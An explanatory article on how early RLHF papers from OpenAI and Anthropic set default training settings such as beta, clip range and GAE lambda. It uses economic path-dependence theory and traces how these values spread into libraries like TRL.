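# How a Few Early Papers Set the Defaults for Training Language Models on Human Preferences

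## The early papers and the training method they shared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. A language model first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, in a large body of text. Because that text contains both good and bad writing, a model that predicts it well may still fail to follow an instruction or summarize a document faithfully. In RLHF, people compare outputs of the language model, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write outputs that the reward model scores highly.

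Between 2019 and 2022, the AI company OpenAI published three papers that applied this method to language models, and its competitor Anthropic published a fourth. Each paper contained a recipe of training steps, model choices and numerical settings that others could copy. Many of the settings later became defaults, which researchers use out of habit or because a software library sets them in code, unless they have a reason to change them. For AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, it matters whether these defaults are good choices or were adopted only because they came first.

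### The three steps

An example from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shows what the method does. A 20-year-old man writes on Reddit that he has his first date tomorrow. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle half an hour to the beach, and he is nervous and wants tips. One candidate summary mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. Another mentions that this is his first date, that they will cycle to the beach, and that he is nervous and excited.

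Training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which researchers further train a pretrained language model on example answers. Here, the examples are summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts under the label "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The resulting SFT model writes passable summaries; the vaguer of the two candidates came from one. But it learns to imitate weak examples as well as strong ones, and the training objective doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms.

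The next step is the reward model. A labeler reads the post and both summaries and picks the better one. Researchers then take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it so that the preferred summary gets the higher number. With $x$ for the post, $y_w$ for the summary the labeler chose, $y_l$ for the one the labeler rejected and $r$ for the reward model's score, the loss is

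$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the labeler picks the cycling summary, and the reward model gives it 1.2 and its rival 0.2. The difference of 1 corresponds to a predicted probability of 73 percent that a labeler would choose the cycling summary, and the loss is about 0.31. Had the labeler picked the rival, the loss would be about 1.31, and training would push the two scores toward each other. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the Reddit users' own summaries score 0 on average.

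The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, which the field calls the policy, usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the loop, the policy generates answers to the prompts in the training set, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer changes the policy's weights a little in response. This repeats many times over. The policy does not receive the raw score, however. It receives

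$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference policy, a frozen model that is usually the SFT model. If training has made the cycling summary 20 times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the deduction is 0.15. An answer that has become less probable gets a small bonus instead. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the deduction is called the KL penalty.

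Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy exploring when it might otherwise settle on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the text the reward model was trained on. That training covered only a limited range of summaries, so the reward model's scores for very different text may be unreliable.

### PPO, the critic and GAE lambda

All four language-model papers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, to adjust the policy's weights to maximize $R$. In each batch, the policy writes answers to several hundred prompts, and PPO then raises the probability of tokens that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse.

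Large changes to the policy are risky because the evidence in a batch comes from the policy as it was when it wrote the answers. PPO therefore tracks the ratio of each token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. The clip range sets how far this ratio can move before moving it further stops improving the training objective. With a clip range of 0.2, raising a good token's ratio above 1.2 or lowering a bad token's ratio below 0.8 brings no further benefit. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely available RLHF library, the ratio should stay around 1.0, and values such as 2.0 or 0.1 indicate that updates are too drastic. Clipping limits how fast the policy changes by comparing it with its own state a few updates earlier, whereas the KL penalty limits its total change from the frozen reference policy.

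PPO can also make several passes, called epochs, over the same batch of answers before discarding them and sampling new ones. More epochs let the model learn more from each batch, but the data becomes more out of date with each pass.

The expectation in "better than expected" comes from the critic, also called the value function or value model, which takes a partial answer and predicts the final reward. The critic is needed because the reward model scores a summary only when it is complete, and a summary may run to 48 tokens. Suppose the critic predicts 0.7 after the opening words of the beach summary and 1.0 once the policy has added that the couple will cycle there. The rise of 0.3 is evidence that the cycling detail helped. A critic can share the policy's network, as one extra output layer, or be a separate network with its own weights.

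The critic's predictions can be wrong, especially early in training, and GAE lambda sets how much to trust them. GAE stands for generalized advantage estimation, a technique that Schulman and other colleagues had published the year before PPO. Write $V_t$ for the critic's prediction just before token $t$ and $r_t$ for any reward or penalty that arrives with that token. The surprise at token $t$ is $\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$, and the credit the token receives is

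$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

This form omits discounting, as all four papers did, so a later reward counts as much as an immediate one. With $\lambda = 1$ the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, and each token's credit is the total reward that followed minus the critic's prediction at that point. That estimate is noisy because it depends on everything that came after the token. With $\lambda = 0$ a token gets credit only for the immediate change in the critic's prediction, which is less noisy but carries over the critic's errors. At $\lambda = 0.95$, an error in the critic's prediction at the end of a summary adds about 36 percent of its size to the credit of a token 20 places earlier, and about 9 percent to that of the opening token in a 48-token summary. The rest of the opening tokens' credit depends on the critic having predicted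 the outcome before the end.

### The papers and their authors

The idea of learning a reward from comparisons is older than its use on language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Its authors were Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei. Reinforcement learning normally requires a programmed reward, such as the score of a game. In their method, a person instead compares two trajectory segments, which are short sequences of what the agent observed and did, and indicates which is better. The agents learned complex tasks without access to the true reward, and people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agents' interactions with the environment.

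Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The team, all at OpenAI, used a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Two tasks were to continue a passage from a book, one in a cheerful style and one in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labelers chose the best of four outputs, so the reward model's loss compared the winner with all four options at once; with only two options, it reduces to the pairwise formula above. The KL penalty came from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for the style tasks, where people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original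 model's 86 percent of the time. But the summarization models, trained with 60,000 labels, were what the team called "smart copiers", which mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, returned to Reddit summarization with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and oversaw the labelers much more closely. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent for a model ten times its size with supervised training alone. The team described its approach as similar to Ziegler's, with some changes to the algorithm. One change was to separate the critic from the policy, and the team supported this choice with an ablation (a comparison run that removes one component).

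In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) widened the task from summaries to nearly anything a customer might type. They started from GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Most of the prompts came from users of OpenAI's service, and the most common uses were generation, question answering and brainstorming. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI's diagram numbered the three steps in the order given above: supervised fine-tuning, reward model and PPO.

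*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported Anthropic's version the same year. The team followed Stiennon and colleagues' approach but applied it to open-ended conversation, with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They found that RLHF lowered the smaller models' scores on standard language tests but raised the larger models' scores on nearly all of them when the prompt contained no worked examples.

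These five papers share many authors. Christiano co-wrote the 2017 paper and all three OpenAI papers on language models. Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper, the Ziegler and Stiennon papers, and the Anthropic paper, which also lists Brown. Jeffrey Wu worked on all three OpenAI papers, and Leike, by then at OpenAI, was one of the two team leads on InstructGPT. Amanda Askell is an author of both 2022 papers, having moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in between. Christiano, Leike and Wu commented on a draft of the Anthropic paper. The PPO algorithm also came from some of the same people. Schulman, its lead author, co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and Alec Radford, another PPO author, worked on the Ziegler and Stiennon papers. A setting shared by two of these papers is therefore weak evidence that two groups arrived at it independently.

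### How the four recipes compare

The table lists the main settings of the four language-model papers. "Not stated" means that the paper's description of its training setup gives no value.

| Setting | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Style of continuations; summaries of Reddit posts and news | Summaries of Reddit posts | Following written instructions | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
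| Policy sizes (parameters) | 774M | 1.3B, 6.7B | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | Seven sizes, 13M to 52B |
| Reference policy | GPT-2, first fine-tuned on books for the style tasks | SFT model | SFT model, with some pretraining text mixed in | Context-distilled model |
| Beta | Adaptive for style; fixed at 0.03 (Reddit) and 0.1 (news) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Critic | Not stated in the paper; shared with the policy in the released code | Separate | Separate, always 6B | Not stated |
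| Starting point of the reward model | The pretrained language model | SFT model | SFT model (main text); GPT-3 fine-tuned on public datasets (appendix) | Language model with extra training on comparisons from public websites |
| Starting point of the critic | Not stated in the paper; output layer with zero weights in the released code | Reward model | Reward model | Not stated |
| PPO epochs per batch | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1, 2 or 4, depending on the experiment |
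| Clip range | Not stated (library default) | Not stated | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GAE lambda | Not stated (library default) | 0.95 | Not stated | Not stated |

All four teams trained a reward model for one pass over human comparison data, then ran PPO with a KL penalty in the reward. Beyond these steps, their methods differed more than the term "standard RLHF" suggests.

The four papers do not all share even the three steps. Ziegler and colleagues began reinforcement learning for their main summarization models directly from GPT-2, without example summaries, and treated a supervised start as a variant. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had no supervised stage on example answers either. Instead, they used context distillation, in which they wrote a long prompt that made a model behave as a helpful assistant, then trained the model to give the same predictions without the prompt. They regarded only the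 collection of feedback, the reward model and the reinforcement learning as essential. The InstructGPT team added a term to the reinforcement learning objective that kept training the policy on ordinary pretraining text, to recover performance lost on standard language tests. The models it called InstructGPT were trained with this term unless the paper specifies otherwise.

The fixed values of beta range from 0.1 to 0.001, but they are not all directly comparable, because the papers scaled their rewards differently and a given beta weighs more heavily against small rewards than against large ones. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to a variance of 1, whereas Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues only shifted its average to zero. In the latter two papers and Anthropic's, a score difference of 1 always stands for the same predicted odds of a labeler's preference, so the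 drop from 0.05 to 0.001 among them is a real difference in how strongly the teams restrained the policy. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues instead chose a target distance from the reference policy and let the training program adjust beta to reach it.

The row for PPO epochs gives the number of passes over each batch, which can differ from the number of updates. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch and updated the weights once per pass, for four updates. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues made one pass but split the batch into eight parts and updated the weights after each, for eight updates. Someone who copies "one epoch" from InstructGPT without splitting the batch into eight parts gets a different procedure.

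The clearest evidence about the critic in the 2019 work comes from outside the paper. OpenAI released the code, and Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), an attempt to reproduce the paper's results exactly, found that the critic was an extra output layer on the policy, with all its weights starting at zero. This fits the remark by Stiennon and colleagues that separating the policy and critic networks was one of their changes. The Ziegler paper specifies a few PPO settings and leaves the others at the "default values" of an existing OpenAI code library, so part of its training setup came from work that had nothing to do with language.

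The teams also acknowledged that they had chosen their settings with limited testing. Stiennon and colleagues based the learning rates for PPO on a few experiments and a rough extrapolation across model sizes. Reinforcement learning for their larger model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running 320 graphics processors for a day, which left little room for trying alternatives. Bai and colleagues scanned several settings but called the scans rudimentary and expected to do better with more experience.

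None of the four papers gives values for all the settings in the table. Stiennon and colleagues omit the clip range, Ouyang and colleagues omit lambda, and Bai and colleagues describe neither lambda nor the critic. Anyone who wanted to run RLHF from the published descriptions had to combine papers, read released code or fill the gaps with the defaults of a PPO library. The later "standard recipe" is therefore a composite. One version combines a separate critic that starts from the reward model and a lambda of 0.95, both from Stiennon and colleagues, with a clip range of 0.2 from the 2022 papers. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the manual page for the PPO program in the TRL library, lists the code of both the Ziegler and the Stiennon papers among its references, although the two teams built their critics differently.

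## What path dependence means and how to test for it

Researchers may keep a setting from an early paper because it works best, because they want comparable results, or because nobody has reconsidered it. They may also keep it because it came first and each use made the next one easier. Economists call this last case path dependence, meaning that present practice depends on the order of early events and not only on which option is best.

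### The keyboard and the adoption model

The standard example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard, whose history the economist Paul David told in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its metal type arms jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce jams. Mechanics at the gun maker Remington nearly finished the QWERTY layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and some rival designs had no arms to jam. Some of these rivals also had a layout with ten letters in the home row that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of the machines without arms began to offer QWERTY as well.

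David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the beginning. A typewriter was worth more to an employer if typists already knew its layout. As more typists learned QWERTY, more employers bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Manufacturers could change a layout cheaply, but typists could not easily unlearn one. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* applies the same conditions to railways, where new lines have nearly always copied the track width of the lines they connect to, even when engineers preferred another.

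The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled path dependence mathematically, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in a 1989 article. His model assumes increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to the next adopter as more people adopt it.

Suppose that research groups arrive one at a time and each must choose between two training programs, A and B. To half of the groups, A is worth 10 and B is worth 7.5 before anyone has adopted either. To the other half, the values are reversed. Each earlier adopter adds 1 to a program's value, for instance by fixing bugs. Write $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the numbers of groups that have already chosen each program. A group that prefers B then gets $7.5 + n_A$ from A and $10 + n_B$ from B, so it switches to A when

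$$n_A - n_B > 2.5$$

Once A leads by three groups, everyone chooses A and the lead can only grow. The same holds for B.

Until one program leads by three, each arriving group is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. If A leads by $x$ groups, its chance of winning is $(x+3)/6$, which is 50 percent at the start, 67 percent after the first group chooses A and 83 percent after the second does too. On average, the contest is settled after nine choices. Someone who knew every group's preferences but not the order of arrival could not predict the winner. Small improvements to the losing program also soon stop mattering. When A is 13 groups ahead, B's value would have to rise by more than 10.5 to attract even a group that preferred B at the outset.

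Arthur showed that the order of arrival stops mattering in the long run if returns are constant or diminishing. His model therefore applies to a default only if using it makes it more attractive to the next user.

### When path dependence does harm

Neither program in this example is better than the other. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995), two economists critical of the keyboard story distinguished three degrees of path dependence by the harm involved.

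- **First degree:** the early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A person who once parted their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known that when they made it. People may regret it, but they did not make an avoidable mistake.
- **Third degree:** a better option was known and feasible, then or later, and people still did not take it.

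Only the third degree is an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis argued that it requires unusual conditions. They examined an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B's payoff grows faster and overtakes A's after thirty adoptions. People who look only at their own immediate payoff will all choose A. But if they know how the payoffs grow and expect many adopters, they can choose B from the start. If nobody knows, the mistake is second-degree. It is third-degree only if someone knows that B is better but fails to persuade the others or to profit from the knowledge.

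David's account of QWERTY made a third-degree claim. He cited 1940s US Navy experiments in which a rival layout, the Dvorak keyboard, repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days, and concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this history in a 1990 paper, and later work gave them some support. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) found that QWERTY was about as good a solution to the jamming problem as its designers could have reached in 1873. According to *Battle of the Keys* (2021), on the history blog Jane Takes On History, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran market experiments and found no lasting lock-in to an inferior product.

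Neither result refutes David entirely. A layout that suited the machines of 1873 could still be a poor one for machines that no longer jam, and a laboratory market may leave out the years of practice that made typists reluctant to switch. Still, the dispute is a warning for anyone who studies inherited settings, because the early date and wide use of a choice are easy to document but establish only the first degree. To show that the choice did harm, a researcher also needs evidence that an alternative works better, and showing that the harm was avoidable takes evidence about what people knew when they made it.

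An early lead does not always decide the outcome either. Sony's Betamax video recorder had almost no competition in the United States for nearly two years, but VHS, whose larger cassette could record for longer, outsold it within months of arriving there.

### Other reasons for agreement

Researchers can also agree on a setting because each group tested the alternatives and found that the same one worked best. In that case, they would have chosen it whichever paper came first. Independent tests are good evidence of this, but agreement among the early RLHF papers is not, because their authors overlap.

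Researchers may also standardize a setting to make results comparable. Two teams that compare reward models may both keep beta at 0.05 so that a difference in results comes from the reward models and not from beta. A shared setting is useful even if it was chosen by accident. Arthur used the example of which side of the road people drive on, where history may decide between left and right but every driver benefits from the agreement. The comparison is skewed, however, when the shared value happens to suit one of the methods being compared.

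Habit involves no growing benefit. A researcher who copies last year's configuration file out of habit could change it without losing anything. David explicitly rejected habit as an explanation for QWERTY because he thought typists and employers were responding sensibly to one another's choices. Pointing out a better value may be enough to end a habit, but a locked-in practice can continue after everyone has heard of the better value.

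*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) sorts the choices developers make in machine learning into three kinds. A choice is intentional if the developer understands its effect and wants it. It is conventional if the developer follows custom or convenience without understanding the effect, or has no other option. It is arbitrary if developers can discover its effects only by training the model and observing the results, as with the random seed that starts a training run. According to the paper, most real choices mix all three.

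The same setting can also change category as it spreads. Stiennon and colleagues intentionally separated the critic from the policy and supported the decision with an experiment. Someone who later copies the separate critic without knowing about the experiment makes a conventional choice. Ganesh and colleagues point out that widespread conventional choices make models from different developers behave alike. An unnoticed flaw can therefore appear in many systems at once.

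### Increasing returns in machine learning

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) described how research ideas can win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better than the alternatives. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes that such a lottery can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on what existing machines do well, as happened when deep learning took off on graphics processors.

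Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, found signs of a similar "software lottery" when they interviewed 26 language processing researchers. One recalled spending about 90 percent of the time re-implementing other people's papers. Once authors released code in common frameworks, it became much easier to run an existing method as a baseline, the result that a new method has to beat. "Things that software makes easy, people are going to do," another researcher said. Shared code also cut the time new students needed to get started from six months to a few weeks. But most researchers now use tools whose design decisions were made by someone else, and they inherit any errors in the code. One interviewee described a widely shared evaluation program that made an unstated assumption about its input and greatly inflated the scores on a well-known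 dataset.

Experience accumulates around a method in the same way. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) analyzes this as a choice between exploiting a known method and exploring others. Each decision to exploit produces more code, more published results and better intuitions about how to make the method work. This makes the method easier to exploit again and the alternatives harder by comparison. As evidence that a leading method can owe its lead to accumulated effort, the paper cites work on image recognition. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, had overtaken an older type, but the older networks became competitive again on large image datasets when researchers gave them some of the same engineering improvements.

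The way a field measures success can strengthen the effect. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) argued that deep learning's victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest also led researchers to judge methods by how they perform with plentiful data and computing power, which favors deep learning. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) described a feedback loop in which benchmarks draw investment to the models that do well on them, and the investment improves those models further.

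The effect of reviewers' expectations is harder to establish. One researcher interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues said that work outside the current paradigm gets bad reviews, but far more interviewees blamed the field's rapid growth than hostility to new ideas. Some also felt that reviewers now demand stronger baselines. This could indirectly favor defaults, because a researcher who changes a familiar setting may need an extra baseline to show that the change did not produce the result.

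Most of this evidence concerns whole families of models or software frameworks, which are much harder to replace than one number in a configuration file. Changing beta takes seconds, but finding out whether the change helped takes further training runs. A default can therefore persist even though it is easy to change, because each team would have to pay for those runs while every other team could use the results.

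Liebowitz and Margolis thought that ownership would often solve such problems, because the owner of a better technology can subsidize its first users and recover the money later. Nobody owns a value of beta, but people still have some incentive to look for a better one, because a company can profit from using it in its own models and an academic can publish the finding. Dominant software frameworks have also lost their lead before. Gururaja and colleagues counted mentions of frameworks in language-processing papers and found that successive frameworks rose and fell, with later leaders reaching higher peaks.

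### Four questions for any default

These distinctions lead to four questions about an inherited setting.

1. Did the people who introduced it test it against alternatives?
2. Does the original reason still hold?
3. Do later users give a reason for it, or only a citation?
4. What happened when someone varied it?

If researchers tested a setting when they introduced it, that suggests they chose it intentionally, though only for the task and model of the time. The second question is based on the keyboard layout, which stayed in use after the jamming that shaped it was no longer a problem. The third question distinguishes intentional use of a setting from use by convention. A citation with no further justification is only weak evidence that a setting is bad, because researchers rarely justify settings that work.

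The fourth question is the most important because only an experiment can measure what is lost by keeping a default. If researchers have tuned the learning rate and batch size around the default, changing the default alone puts the alternative at a disadvantage, so for a fair comparison they should tune both versions with the same effort.

### Two hard cases

The PPO clip range of 0.2 came to language models from work on games and robots. When Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in 2017, they compared 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on seven simulated robot tasks, and 0.2 had the highest average score. For Atari games they used a range that started at 0.1 and shrank during training, so they did not treat 0.2 as a universal value. The reason for limiting each update also applies to language models, but the robot results are weaker evidence for using 0.2 there. Ouyang and colleagues still reported using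 0.2 for InstructGPT without giving a reason.

The clip range may affect language models differently from robots, because language models choose each token from tens of thousands of options, most of them very unlikely. With a clip range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 50 percent can rise to 60 percent before PPO stops rewarding the increase, whereas a token at 0.1 percent can rise only to 0.12 percent. The limit therefore slows the growth of rare but useful tokens. In 2025 DAPO, a recipe for training models to reason, raised the upper limit to 0.28, kept the lower one at 0.2, and reported more varied outputs and higher accuracy. The symmetric range thus seems to have hurt results in at least one later use, but nobody in 2017 could have learned that from robots. This fits second-degree path dependence better than third-degree. Anyone can change the number in seconds, so it has probably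 lasted more because of convention and the cost of testing than because of lock-in.

The other case comes from a footnote in Stiennon and colleagues' paper. The team trained its reinforcement learning models with 32-bit weights but its supervised models for Reddit summaries with 16-bit weights, which take less memory but are rounded more coarsely. Near a weight of 1, neighboring 16-bit values are about 0.001 apart, so an update of 0.00001 disappears. The team attributes the mismatch to "a historical reason". It had found that 32-bit weights improved reinforcement learning and adopted them for those runs, then forgot to correct for the difference when people compared the two kinds of model.

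Despite the footnote's wording, this was an oversight within one project. The order of events did shape the result in favor of the method the paper was promoting. But the team had tested the 32-bit format for reinforcement learning, and it estimated that using 32-bit weights for the supervised models would have helped them about as much as making them less than 20 percent larger. That is far too little to explain why the RLHF model beat a supervised model ten times its size. The team also wasn't locked in, because no one else's choices depended on the 16-bit models and retraining them would have removed the problem.

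## How settings passed from papers into code and later papers

When the four papers left out a setting, later users of RLHF sometimes took it from software. Readers can trace individual values from one project to the next through released code, library manuals and the appendices of later papers. Unusual values are the most useful for this, because two groups are unlikely to have chosen the same one independently.

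### OpenAI's 2019 code release

OpenAI released code with the Ziegler paper in September 2019, but Ziegler and colleagues explained that it ran only with the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about a sixth the size of the model in the paper. They also released some of the human labels, although these compared outputs of the larger model.

The release also left out online data collection, in which labelers keep comparing new outputs from the policy during reinforcement learning and researchers retrain the reward model on the results. It included only the offline method, in which labelers compare outputs from the original language model before reinforcement learning starts. People liked the results of the two methods about equally on the style tasks, but they preferred the online model's Reddit summaries 71 percent of the time. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from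 human preferences* (2019), reported that the offline method had performed poorly on summarization. It also said that online collection was hard to run, since a bug in any component could break the whole system and new labels had to arrive within about half an hour.

Even this version was hard to run by 2023, when Hugging Face tried it. Some of OpenAI's original data had disappeared or become corrupted. The code needed eight V100 graphics processors with 32 gigabytes of memory each, and only Amazon's cloud service offered them as a set, at about $31 an hour. One summarization run took almost four days and cost nearly $3,000. Most researchers therefore had good reason to use a newer library.

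### TRL, trlX and EasyDeL

Hugging Face's TRL library was one of the main ways the 2019 settings spread. According to the *Trainer* page of the manual for version 0.1.1, TRL's PPO program "largely follows the structure introduced in" the Ziegler paper. Its defaults were a gamma of 1 (no discounting of later rewards), a lambda of 0.95, a clip range of 0.2 and four epochs per batch. Beta was adaptive, as in the 2019 style tasks, starting at 0.2 with a target KL divergence of 6.

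Several of these values match the OpenAI code. When Hugging Face later reconstructed that code, it found the same target of 6 for the style tasks and the same "horizon" of 10,000, which controls how quickly beta adjusts. The starting beta in OpenAI's code was 0.15, however, and TRL's manual gives no reason for using 0.2.

The learning rate is stronger evidence of copying. Ziegler and colleagues used $1.41 \times 10^{-5}$ for the style tasks, a number close to $\sqrt{2} \times 10^{-5}$ that few people would pick. The TRL 0.1.1 manual describes the default as $1.41 \times 10^{-5}$, although the code printed just above that description has $1 \times 10^{-5}$. By version 0.11.4, the code also had $1.41 \times 10^{-5}$.

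The same number can also have a different effect when copied to a new task. In the 2019 style tasks, the policy wrote 24 tokens after each book passage, so a KL target of 6 worked out to an average of 0.25 per token. If a TRL user kept that target while training a model to write 480-token answers, the average would be 0.0125 per token, a twentieth as much. The manual's description of the target does not mention answer length.

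Hugging Face changed its account of where TRL came from before it changed the default settings. In the manual for version 0.11.4, it described the PPO trainer as "heavily inspired by the original OpenAI learning to summarize work", meaning the project of Stiennon and colleagues. That team had used a fixed beta of 0.05, but version 0.11.4 still had the adaptive beta, with a starting value of 0.2 and a target of 6. Someone using the defaults to reproduce the Stiennon recipe would therefore have applied a different KL penalty.

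CarperAI, an open-source research group, built a second library, trlX, whose PPO configuration uses many of the same setting names as TRL, including the abbreviations "init_kl_coef" and "lam". But the configuration class has no default values for these settings, so users must supply them or start from an example file. One starting point was *Implementing RLHF*, a Weights & Biases tutorial on rebuilding the Stiennon summarization project with trlX. The shared names suggest a common source, but a shared learning rate would be much stronger evidence that anyone copied the numbers.

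There is unusually clear evidence that EasyDeL, an open-source library for training models in Google's JAX framework, took PPO settings from TRL. An older version of EasyDeL had a PPO configuration with the same starting beta, target, horizon, lambda, clip range and number of epochs as TRL, and the same default of 20,000 training steps. By default, it also logged users' experiments under a project named "trl".

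### Rebuilding the early experiments

Two projects led by Shengyi Huang tried to recover the details missing from the early papers. In the 2023 post "The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO", a Hugging Face team rebuilt the style tasks from OpenAI's 2019 code and closely matched its learning curves. The post lists 20 details, many of them absent from the paper. For example, OpenAI's code rescales the rewards within each batch, a step called whitening, and keeps generating tokens after the end-of-text token. The team did not reproduce the summarization results. In its trial run, the reward went up, but the "smart copier" behavior did not appear.

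The post separately describes a problem with Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Because of this problem, copying every setting exactly from TensorFlow to PyTorch would still have changed how the model trained. Adam divides each change by a running measure of recent gradient size plus a small constant, epsilon. In TensorFlow, which OpenAI's code used, epsilon stays fixed. PyTorch, which Hugging Face used, in effect shrinks epsilon early in training, which makes the early updates larger. On the first step, an epsilon of $10^{-5}$ acts like one of about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. After two epochs, the largest increase in any token's probability was a factor of 1.81 with PyTorch's Adam, compared with 1.23 in OpenAI's code, and PPO's clipping took effect 4.4 times as often. The problem was worse in a larger GPT-2 model.

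The following year, Huang and colleagues at Hugging Face and elsewhere set out to reproduce the Stiennon paper's results in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). They trained Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds for each size. They used one learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had set the rate separately for each stage. Larger models did better, as in the original. As judged by GPT-3.5, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries were better than the Reddit users' own nearly 80 percent of the time. The paper lists 25 implementation details, including that the reward model's outputs before the final token are almost always negative.

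The Hugging Face team had to guess at some points in its reproduction. Stiennon and colleagues trained the policy on a million episodes, each consisting of one post and one generated summary, but the supervised dataset contained only 116,722 training posts. Hugging Face made an "educated guess" that the original team had reused these posts, and its table of settings gives the training length as about 8.56 epochs. According to the Stiennon paper's appendix, however, the original team used a larger set of 287,790 posts for reinforcement learning, which needs no example summaries, and set aside about 5 percent of them, so a million episodes came to fewer than four epochs. The difference may not matter much to the results, but anyone who relies on the reproduction's table will assume that 8.56 epochs was the original setting.

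A guess about how unfinished summaries were scored lasted longer. In the 2019 style tasks, OpenAI had given a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a period between its 16th and 24th tokens, because a clean ending made the labelers' job easier. Huang's team noticed that the Stiennon model's summaries always ended properly and suspected a similar rule, with a score of −1 for any summary that lacked an end-of-text token. In TRL's recent manual, Hugging Face recommends this kind of penalty to PPO users in general, but TRL subtracts a fixed amount from the score instead of replacing it. With a penalty of 1, an unfinished answer that would otherwise have scored 4 gets 3 under TRL's rule and −1 under the older rule.

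Both projects also reported a mismatch in how the reward model's new output layer starts out. The layer begins with small random weights, and the Stiennon paper gives their distribution as

$$\mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{d+1}\right)$$

where $d$ is the width of the model. According to Hugging Face, the code has $1/\sqrt{d+1}$ instead, and the printed version is a minor typo. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, $d$ is 2,048, so the two values are about 0.0005 and 0.022.

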